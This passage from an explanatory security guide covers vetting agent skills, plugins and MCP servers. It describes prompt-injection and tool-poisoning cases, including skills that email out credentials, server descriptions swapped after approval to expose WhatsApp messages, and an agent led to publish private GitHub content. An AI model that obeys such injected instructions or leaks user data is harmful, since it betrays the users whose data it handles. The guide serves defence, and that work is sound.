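Scanners also disagree. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Rivera, Appel and Paz) compares three kinds of scanner on 67,453 ClawHub skills: the malware-checking service VirusTotal, a set of fixed rules, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector. All three flagged the same skill in only 0.69% of cases, and no two agreed on more than 10.4% of the skills that either had flagged. They disagree partly because they look for different problems, so a clean result from one scanner is weak evidence that a skill is free of the problems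 the others look for.

### Why steering text is harder to judge than code

A malicious program has to do something a scanner can recognise, such as opening a password file. Written instructions in a skill are harder to detect because they can have the same effect in countless wordings, none of which needs to look technical. Since a skill consists of commands, it also doesn't help to follow the usual advice for spotting an injection, which is to be wary of commands in material that should only be data.

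The same sentence in a skill can be harmless or harmful depending on the task. Gao and colleagues give the example of a skill that drafts a report and emails it to the recipient the user named. The malicious version also emails the user's credentials file to that recipient. Both emails go to an approved address through an approved tool. A scanner that checks the package before any task exists has no information about what the user will want to send, or to whom.

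A scanner that uses a language model can also be attacked, because the model has to read the skill's text, which may contain an attacker's instructions to it. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent that therefore treats everything it inspects as untrusted. Such precautions should help, but prompt injection remains an unsolved problem for scanners as well as for the agents they protect.

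Gao and colleagues conclude that some checks can only be done while the skill runs. Before each task, their system sets who may receive which information, and how much of it. Ordinary code then checks every outgoing message against those rules. In tests on pairs of malicious and harmless skills, the system stopped every attempted attack and blocked no legitimate work, while a general allow list of addresses let 75% of the attacks through. The approach suits tasks that send specific information to a known recipient, like the emailed report. Such rules would be much harder to write for an open-ended request to improve a project's code.

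### A trial with fake data

Running the skill shows what it does, however it is written. The developer could run it in the VM she keeps for strangers' pull requests, with a small practice project and fake credentials where real ones are normally stored. The agent needs a working key for its model provider, so she should use one with a low spending limit and cancel it afterwards. If a fake credential appears in an outgoing request, she can delete the skill and report it.

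*From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) uses much the same method, running the skill with an agent in a short-lived sandbox that contains synthetic files and planted values. The agent is needed because the skill's written instructions, rather than its scripts, may trigger the harmful behaviour. Fixed rules then classify each suspicion as confirmed, refuted or inconclusive, and no model decides whether the skill is malicious.

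A trial is especially useful for checking a scanner's warnings. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) ran 25 skills that its own scanner had flagged with high confidence. Eighteen behaved maliciously, four were unclear and three were false alarms. The false alarms were all security testing tools, which have legitimate reasons to handle credentials.

A trial in which nothing suspicious happens is much weaker evidence. Liu and colleagues ran each suspect skill several times within one minute, and some triggers never fired in that time, so a short test can miss malicious behaviour that starts only under a particular condition. Using the skill on several ordinary tasks over a few days would catch more, as would keeping it in the VM permanently if the work allows.

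### What pins and signatures establish

This vetting applies to only one copy of the skill. If the publisher changes the skill the next day, the developer will be running code she hasn't reviewed. She can prevent this by pinning the skill to a commit, an exact snapshot of the code with a 40-character identifier. A signature instead identifies who produced the file.

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
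|---|---|---|
| Version number | What the author calls this release | Whether the code behind the number has changed |
| Pin to a commit | That the code is the copy somebody reviewed, if the harness verifies it | Whether the review was any good |
| Signature | That a particular publisher produced the file and nobody has altered it since | Whether the publisher is honest and still controls the account |

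The *Security Reference* for Animus, a small agent project, describes how its installer checks for a trusted publisher's signature on each plugin before copying it to the user's machine. The check relies on the identity of the automated GitHub build that produced the file, so users have no key to manage. But someone who took over the publisher's repository could presumably make that build sign a malicious version.

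Neither check covers what a skill downloads later. Snyk describes a skill for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that has the agent check for new instructions every few hours and replace its current ones. Whoever runs the site could redirect the agents of 1.5 million users without changing the package they installed, so pinning that package wouldn't prevent it. Snyk advises authors to make skills self-contained, and the developer can reasonably refuse any that aren't.

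### Plugin4Shell

In September 2026, AIR disclosed Plugin4Shell, a flaw in how four harnesses handled pinned plugins. The harnesses requested the pinned version of a plugin but did not verify that the code they installed matched it. Anyone who controlled the plugin's repository could supply different code, and the harness would still report the pinned version. The attack did not require the victim to click anything or make a mistake, and plugins from carefully reviewed marketplaces were as exposed as any others.

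Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes the missing safeguard as one line of code, which compares the installed copy with the pin and stops if they differ. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) matched AIR's account against the vendors' pages on 27 September:

| Harness | Status at the end of September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released in June |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
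| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring it |

Anthropic's release notes for 2.1.179 did not mention the fix, so a user who read them to decide whether to update would have had no reason to hurry. This is an argument for updating harnesses promptly whatever the notes contain. For the same reason, the lack of any mention of a fix in Copilot's notes proves little either way. Copilot users can ask GitHub, or treat their pins as unverified until they hear otherwise.

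AIR argues that a marketplace can't fully solve the problem, because the harness resolves the pin on the user's machine. The argument is correct, though it also favours AIR's other products. A pin doesn't guarantee what gets installed unless something checks the result. For a skill, the developer can avoid relying on the harness by downloading the folder, reviewing that copy and installing from it.

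### Reviewing each update

Pinning also holds back security fixes, so the developer will sometimes have to move the pin to a newer version. She can usually review just the differences between the two versions on the code host, which in a small skill are often only a few lines. New hooks, new downloads, new addresses and any change to the skill's instructions about permissions deserve a careful look. A large rewrite or a new maintainer justifies repeating the whole review, including the trial.

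Automatic updates skip this step, so it is best to leave them off for anything with scripts or hooks. Somebody then has to remember to check for fixes, and a person with 30 plugins probably won't, so a short list of plugins is easier to keep safe.

### What Agent Plugins 1.0 requires

Until recently, an author who supported several harnesses had to package the same plugin separately for each. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) announced a common format, published on 6 August with Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, OpenAI, Vercel and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. Google joined as a core maintainer the same day.

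The Agent Plugins specification helps with security in some ways. A harness must refuse any file path in the package that leads outside the plugin's own folder. Connections to hosted MCP servers must be encrypted, and authors must not put passwords or tokens in the connection settings. Skills and MCP servers have fixed locations, so a reviewer knows where to look for them.

The Agent Plugins format lacks most of what a vetting process needs. The manifest must identify the format version and name the plugin, but the author, version and source repository are optional, and a harness must not reject a plugin just because its repository address isn't recognisable. The specification points out that its rules on file paths do not sandbox the programs a plugin starts. Vercel's *Introducing Agent Plugins* explains that the format deliberately leaves installation, distribution and policy to others.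 That is a defensible choice for a packaging format, but it means that conforming to Agent Plugins 1.0 does not show that a plugin is safe.

Hooks are outside the common format. Each harness keeps such extras in its own folder, under its own rules, so the same plugin can behave differently in Claude Code and Copilot. The developer should read the folder for the harness she uses. The harness must also preserve a plugin's data folder, which can hold installed dependencies, when the plugin updates. Updating from a malicious version to a clean one may therefore leave the malicious version's files in place.

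### What registries check

The two registries in Liu and colleagues' study mostly index public code repositories and enforce no vetting of their own. Li and colleagues find that the major community marketplaces generally don't require a security review before publication. Registry maintainers did remove all 157 skills that Liu and colleagues reported, but eight of the 76 that Snyk found were still available when Snyk published. Removing a skill stops new installations but doesn't delete the copies people already have.

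OpenClaw's registry now shows users the results of several checks. The entry for OpenClaw's *Agent Passport System* (2026), a plugin for verifying trust, warns that the plugin runs when OpenClaw starts and can influence plugin installations and high-risk tool calls, and it recommends leaving one sensitive feature off. These details are more useful than a green tick because users can see what they are accepting. One scanner did not run because the release contains no skills, so "audited" can mean different checks for different packages.

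Snyk goes further and recommends holding back any skill with a critical finding until a person has reviewed it. On its February figures, that would have meant reviewing 534 of 3,984 skills by hand. A registry with a few staff could do this once, but probably couldn't keep up with the rate at which people now publish skills.

### Allow lists for companies and individuals

Government guidance for organisations recommends trusted registries and allow lists of approved tools. In a company, one person with the right skills can vet a plugin, pin it and add it to the list, and the harness then refuses everything else. One careful review then serves all the staff, and people in the middle of other work don't have to decide whether a plugin is safe. Digital Matters adds that companies should control who may add new plugin sources and know which repositories their pins point to. The list also needs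 an owner who revisits its entries, because old approvals can become outdated.

A developer working on her own laptop has to do the vetting herself, and reading, scanning and trying out one plugin properly probably takes an hour or more. With a skill, she can often save time by reading a stranger's version for ideas and then writing her own. A good set of instructions for reviewing code, for example, may be a page of plain prose. Her version will contain no scripts or downloads that she didn't put there, and nobody else can update it.

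## Vetting MCP servers

The developer can replace a stranger's skill with a page of her own instructions, but an MCP server is a program and takes longer to write. If she wants the agent to look things up in her company's database, some program has to hold the database password, send the queries and return the rows. She will probably use a server somebody else wrote, so she has to vet both its code and the text it gives the model.

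### One exchange, step by step

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification released on 28 July 2026, describes how a harness and a server communicate. Suppose the developer installs a database server and asks the agent why an order has the wrong total.

1. The harness starts the server on her laptop or connects to it over the internet. In the first case she is trusting the author's code, and in the second she is trusting the operator.
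2. The harness asks the server for its tools. The server returns a name, a description and a list of accepted inputs for each one, and the harness adds them to the model's context. The author's text has now reached the model, although no tool has run.
3. The model reads the descriptions, picks the tool for running queries and writes a query. It chooses on the strength of the description, which may not match what the code does.
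4. The harness sends the query to the server, perhaps after asking the developer. The server now has whatever data the model put into the query.
5. The server runs the query and returns the rows, which enter the model's context. If customers typed some of the text in those rows, strangers can now influence the model too.

A server can also respond to a call with a question for the user, and the harness then repeats the call with the answer. The Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement of the July version quotes Supabase, a database company that wants to use this to confirm queries that would delete data. Such a question can catch a mistake by the model, but it does not protect against a dishonest server, which can leave the question out.

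### Two risks in one server

According to Anthropic, any outside resource an agent uses can both run harmful code and carry a prompt injection. Pinning a version, verifying a signature and reading the source all address the first risk but miss much of the second, because even a flawless database server will return a row in which a customer has written instructions to the agent.

Most of what goes wrong with servers falls under one of six failures.

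| Failure | How it could affect the laptop | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive description | A tool's description steers the model into handing over data the tool doesn't need | Reading the descriptions, and seeing the inputs before each call |
| Look-alike name | Two servers offer a tool called "search", and the agent uses the wrong one | Labelling each tool with its server |
| Change after approval | The server starts offering different tools a month later | Pinning, and comparing tool lists |
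| Influence between servers | A weather server's description changes how the agent uses the database server | Keeping sensitive servers in separate sessions |
| Over-broad token | A server that needs one repository can reach all of them | A narrower token |
| Ordinary software flaw | The server runs an attacker's input as a command | Updates and a sandbox |

The Model Context Protocol specification requires little that would prevent look-alike names. Tool names need to be unique only within one server, and server names may not be unique either. The specification suggests that harnesses add a server identifier to each tool's name. An identifier the user chose would be safer than one the server supplied.

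The hardest failure to find by vetting is one server influencing another, because it depends on what else the user has installed. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog therefore treats risk as a property of the whole session. Vetting a new server for a laptop that already has five means considering what it could make the agent do with the others.

### The WhatsApp, GitHub and Inspector cases

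The NSA illustrates these failures with several public cases. In one from 2025, researchers at the security company Invariant Labs connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server showed a harmless tool description at installation, then replaced it with one that led the agent to expose WhatsApp messages without the user's approval. Reviewing only the WhatsApp server would have missed the attack, as would reviewing the malicious server only on the day it was installed.

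The malicious server appears to have changed its tool list as a side effect of other requests, which the July 2026 specification forbids. An attacker won't follow that rule, so the harness has to detect the change itself. *Exposed by Design* (2026) describes a test that records a server's tools, requests the list again later and reports any difference the server did not announce.

The second case is GitHub's MCP server, which Willison also used as an example of a tool that combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. According to the NSA, users gave the server blanket access to act for them across public and private repositories. Invariant Labs showed that an agent could read private material and publish it in a public repository. In July 2026, GitHub (2026) announced support for the new specification, but the changes it lists concern scaling, extensions and faster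 connections. A user who wants the server to reach only one repository should still give it a token limited to that repository.

The third case was an ordinary flaw in MCP Inspector, a program for testing servers. Inspector accepted unverified input, which let attackers run code on the tester's computer. Version 0.14.1 fixed this. Developers might well use Inspector to examine a server before trusting it, so they should check that their copy is up to date.

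Similar flaws keep appearing. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) collects 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers. On 20 October 2026, the MCP project published five security advisories for its official TypeScript toolkit, which developers use to build servers and clients. One flaw could send one client's responses to another client, and a second let a server accept tokens meant for a different service. KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026) reports that three of the five fixes require developers to change their own code or settings as well as update the toolkit. The toolkit flaws do not affect servers that communicate only over stdio, the direct channel between a program and the one that started it. Most local servers in Claude Code and Cursor work this way.

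### How common the weaknesses are

In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected all 21,643 servers listed in the official MCP registry in August 2026 and scanned the source code of 14,353. Kraishan checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand, and only 56% were real. The study therefore gives an estimate corrected for false alarms alongside each raw figure.

| Weakness | Servers the scanner flagged | Corrected estimate |
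|---|---|---|
| Open to the network without a login | 9.57% | 6.83% |
| Dependencies not pinned | 2.96% | 2.75% |
| Fetching addresses without checking them | 1.33% | 0.95% |
| Passing the user's token on to another service | 0.68% | 0.54% |
| Running input as a command | 1.06% | 0.18% |
| Deceptive tool descriptions | 0% | None calculated |

The most common weakness, and the easiest to fix, is a server on the laptop that accepts connections from the whole network. Anyone on the same café Wi-Fi may be able to connect to it. The developer can usually change one setting so that the server accepts connections only from the laptop itself, or choose a server that uses stdio.

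The scanner found no deceptive tool descriptions, although they are the best-known attack on MCP. Kraishan puts the rate of overt cases below 0.027%, but that limit holds only if the scanner examined descriptions from every server. It recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories, so a limit of about 0.09% seems more accurate. Neither figure covers disguised instructions or a remote server that changes its descriptions later. Blatant attacks in the public registry are probably rare, and a developer is more likely to install a carelessly written server than a malicious one.

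Popularity is a weak guide to a server's security, as it was for skills. Across all servers, Kraishan finds essentially no correlation between a repository's stars and its number of scanner findings. The scanner flagged a serious weakness in 7.5% of the most popular tenth of servers, compared with 11.1% overall.

### Servers that change after approval

The NSA warns that a server the user has already approved can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without a new approval request. The change may be a useful improvement or the start of an attack, and the user may not find out about it.

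Kraishan compared versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one version. About half (51.1%) had changed their description, packages or internet address, and 40.6% had done so without changing any identifier. Much of this is harmless, because the count includes every reworded description. More worrying, 370 servers kept their names but moved to a different internet host. Most were surely routine moves, but neither the registry nor a harness can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

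Of the servers that changed at all, half had already changed on the day of their first release. Kraishan concludes that a review at installation may be out of date the same day. This conclusion seems too strong, since server authors often correct a new listing within hours and most users install it later. A greater weakness is that the registry does not record tool definitions, so a server can completely change what its tools do while its registry entry stays the same.

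Servers that had changed silently had nearly three times the odds of a serious finding. Kraishan suggests that careless development probably explains both the silent changes and the serious findings. A developer choosing between two similar database servers could therefore treat a history of unexplained changes in one as a reason to choose the other.

### Local and remote servers

Where a server runs determines which of these checks the developer can make.

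| Question | Local server | Remote server |
|---|---|---|
| Can she read the code? | Yes, if the author publishes it | Perhaps, but she can't confirm that the operator runs the same code |
| Can she stop it from changing? | Yes, by pinning it | No |
| What can it reach on the laptop? | Whatever her account can, unless she sandboxes it | Only what the harness sends |
| Who else receives the data? | Nobody, unless the server sends it on | The operator |
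| Who installs security fixes? | She does | The operator |

A local server loses its main advantage if the command that starts it downloads the newest release each time, because its code can then change as freely as a remote server's. It also runs with the developer's permissions.

Anthropic continually reviews the remote servers in its connector directory. It advises users to treat other remote servers as untrusted and to test them first with fake data, in an environment where a malicious tool could do little harm. A server could behave differently after the test, so users should still limit the data and tokens they give it.

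### The NSA's preference and Cowork's design

The NSA recommends always preferring a local server for private data, to reduce the risk of leaks. Anthropic moved local servers from Claude Cowork's VM to the host. These choices are compatible, but they protect different things.

The NSA's advice protects the data from the operator of a remote server. If the developer's database server runs on her laptop, no extra company receives the customer records, though the model's provider still receives them, as it does anything the agent reads. The advice helps less with a local server that forwards requests to an online service, because the data still leaves the laptop.

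Anthropic's decision to run local MCP servers on the host, outside the VM, mainly improves reliability and oversight. Inside the VM, the servers were harder to audit, tended to break when the VM updated, and could not work with other programs on the computer, such as databases. On the host, a company's security software can monitor a server like any other program. But the VM no longer protects the host from the server, so a malicious server could read the user's files. Anthropic treats local servers like any other software a user chooses to install and lets administrators decide which ones to allow.

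That is reasonable for a company whose administrators vet software, but less suitable for an individual, who may assume that everything in Cowork runs inside the VM. The developer can have both kinds of protection by running a local server in its own container, with access only to the database. She then has to maintain the container, including the network settings that let it reach the database.

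### What the specification requires

The NSA reviewed the November 2025 version of MCP, and the July 2026 version changed some of what it criticised. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the new version removes protocol-level sessions, which the NSA feared an attacker could take over, and no longer lets servers send unsolicited requests to the harness. A server that needs to remember something between calls now gives the model a reference to pass back. The server has to check that each reference belongs to the person using it, or the same risk returns.

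Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation as a whole optional in the new version, and its detailed rules apply to servers that choose to support it. Local servers that use stdio should instead take their credentials from the environment in which the harness starts them. News reports have overstated what the new version requires. For example, SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reports that it mandates OAuth 2.1, a standard for granting a program limited access to an account.

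The rules on installing local servers come from the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*. The table separates requirements ("must") from recommendations ("should"), because a harness can leave out a recommendation and still conform.

| Subject | Firm requirement | Recommendation only |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | A server that uses authorisation must accept only tokens issued for it, and must not pass them on | The harness should request only the permissions it needs |
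| Installing a local server | A harness with one-click installation must show the full command, warn that it runs code and wait for approval | The harness should run the server in a sandbox |
| Tool calls | The server must check all inputs | A person should be able to refuse any call and see its inputs first |
| A tool's description of its own behaviour | The harness must distrust labels such as "read-only" unless it trusts the server | None needed |
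| Changes to the tool list | The list must not vary from one connection to another | The server should announce changes to harnesses that have asked to hear of them |

The token rule addresses a problem the NSA raised, in which one service's token works at another. The recommendation on narrow permissions has a gap, because if a server does not specify the permissions it needs, the harness requests every one on the server's published list. That list is supposed to be minimal, but Model Context Protocol describes publishing all possible permissions as a common mistake. The developer should read the login page before she agrees, and refuse a server that requests write access when she only needs read access.

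MCP's authentication rules protect a user only if the server's author has adopted them. Dhamsania (2026) warns in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that older servers may not have adopted the newer rules. Before installing a remote server, the user can check which version of the MCP specification it supports.

### What the registry verifies

The MCP project's registry has been in preview since its launch in September 2025. Before publishing a server, its author has to prove control of a GitHub account or an internet domain, and the registry ties the server's name to that account or domain. A name that begins with a company's own domain is therefore good evidence that the company, or someone who has taken over its domain, published the entry. If the name begins with a GitHub username, it shows only that whoever controls that account published the entry, and anyone can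 open an account with a name that resembles a company's.

The registry checks far less about the server itself. According to its documentation, it leaves security scanning to the package registries that store the code and to marketplaces that build on its data. Anyone can report a malicious entry, and maintainers can then remove it (Model Context Protocol, 2025). But users should assume "minimal-to-no moderation", according to the registry's moderation policy. The registry group's April 2026 charter sets no date for a finished version.

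A developer can use a registry listing to confirm a server's publisher and find its source code. For servers that come as container images, Model Context Protocol's *Package Types* lets the server's author identify the image by its digest, a fingerprint computed from the exact contents. The developer can pin the image to that digest, because any change to the image produces a different one.

### What a signature does not prove

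A signature is stronger evidence of a server's origin than a name, but it doesn't certify what the code does. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) built a validly signed tool that read text from scanned documents as advertised but also leaked confidential data.

They then tested the tool against MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta that limits which files and addresses a server can reach. The defence blocked direct transfers to unlisted addresses in every trial, but the tool still leaked data through a permitted address. The researchers regard this as a limit of the approach rather than a bug, because MCPGuard-Dynamic was designed to control where data goes, not which data is sent. In a wider test with 91 malicious variants, an allow list stopped all 71 that contacted an attacker's own address but none of the 20 that used a permitted one. The researchers generated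 the variants themselves, so the proportions do not show how real attackers behave.

Aun and colleagues propose a defence that limits the data a tool receives. It keeps one clean copy of the server that never receives user data, and makes a temporary copy of it for each call. If a call involves several destinations with different rights, the defence makes a separate temporary copy for each group of destinations. Each temporary copy receives only the data its destinations may see, and is deleted afterwards. Hidden code can still run, but it has no other data to leak. Aun and colleagues detected no leaks in 153 attack runs, whereas the defences they compared it with leaked in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs. Calls that needed a single temporary copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, which a user would hardly notice.

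The system is a prototype for Python servers on Linux, and somebody has to label which data each destination may receive, which few individuals would do for their own files. It also doesn't stop a harmful command to a permitted destination, such as a query that deletes orders. The developer can still apply the idea by restarting a server before she moves from one client's documents to another's, and by giving it only the files the task needs. A restart clears the server's memory, but not anything it has saved to disk.

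### Vetting a database server

The NSA wrote its recommendations for organisations, but most also apply to a single laptop. Suppose the developer has found an open-source MCP server that runs locally and connects to her company's database of customer orders.

1. **Choose a maintained project.** The NSA points out that the MCP project has archived many popular servers. She checks that somebody still answers security reports, because a server with no maintainer will never get a fix. Recent activity alone doesn't show that the code is good. Kraishan found no reliable link between recent updates and fewer serious findings.
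2. **Review the code.** The NSA advises organisations to apply their strictest review to MCP servers. She reads the command that starts the server, every tool description, the code that handles queries, and any code that contacts an outside address. She then pins the version she has read.
3. **Narrow the permissions.** She asks for a database account that can only read, and only the tables about orders. A test copy with invented customers would be better still. The limit has to be in the database, because a tool that its author labels "read-only" may not be.
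4. **Sandbox the server.** She runs it in a container that can reach the database but not her home folder, the project or the internet. She passes it the database password and none of her other credentials.
5. **Check the parameters.** The server should reject malformed or oversized queries, stop slow ones and cap the number of rows. If it lacks these limits, she can set some of them on the database account.
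6. **Inspect the output.** Order notes contain text that customers typed, so a note could carry an injection. The NSA suggests checking the length of results and scanning them for injected instructions. It also cautions that proxies built to inspect MCP traffic are still immature, so she shouldn't rely on one to catch everything.
7. **Keep an inventory.** She records the server's version, its database account, the date of her review and a copy of its tool list. If a later list differs, even in the wording of one description, she reviews the server again before using it.
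8. **Patch it.** She subscribes to the project's security notices. As the October advisories show, an update may also need a change of settings, so she reads the notes as well as installing the new version.

If she has time for only one step, it should be setting up the narrow database account. The account limits the damage from a bad description, a malicious update, an ordinary flaw or a mistake by the model, and she doesn't have to work out which. Setting it up takes a few minutes if she administers the database. Otherwise, she can ask a colleague to do it.

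A read-only account does not stop the agent from revealing what it has read. The NSA recommends grouping tools by the sensitivity of their data, and on a laptop separate sessions are the simplest way to do this. The developer can turn the database server on when she investigates an order and off before she reviews a stranger's pull request. The stranger's text and the customer records then stay in separate contexts, unless the harness carries something over in its memory.

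Two of the NSA's other recommendations matter less on the developer's own laptop. Signing MCP messages would do little for a local server that communicates with the harness over stdio. Instead of scanning the network for forgotten servers, she can check the harness's settings and remove the servers she no longer uses.

If the only suitable server were remote, she could not pin it or put it in a container, and reading its published code would prove little. She could still give it the narrow account, try it first on the invented customers and check its tool list for changes from time to time. Since the operator would receive every row the agent requested, she would also need her employer's permission before connecting it to real orders.
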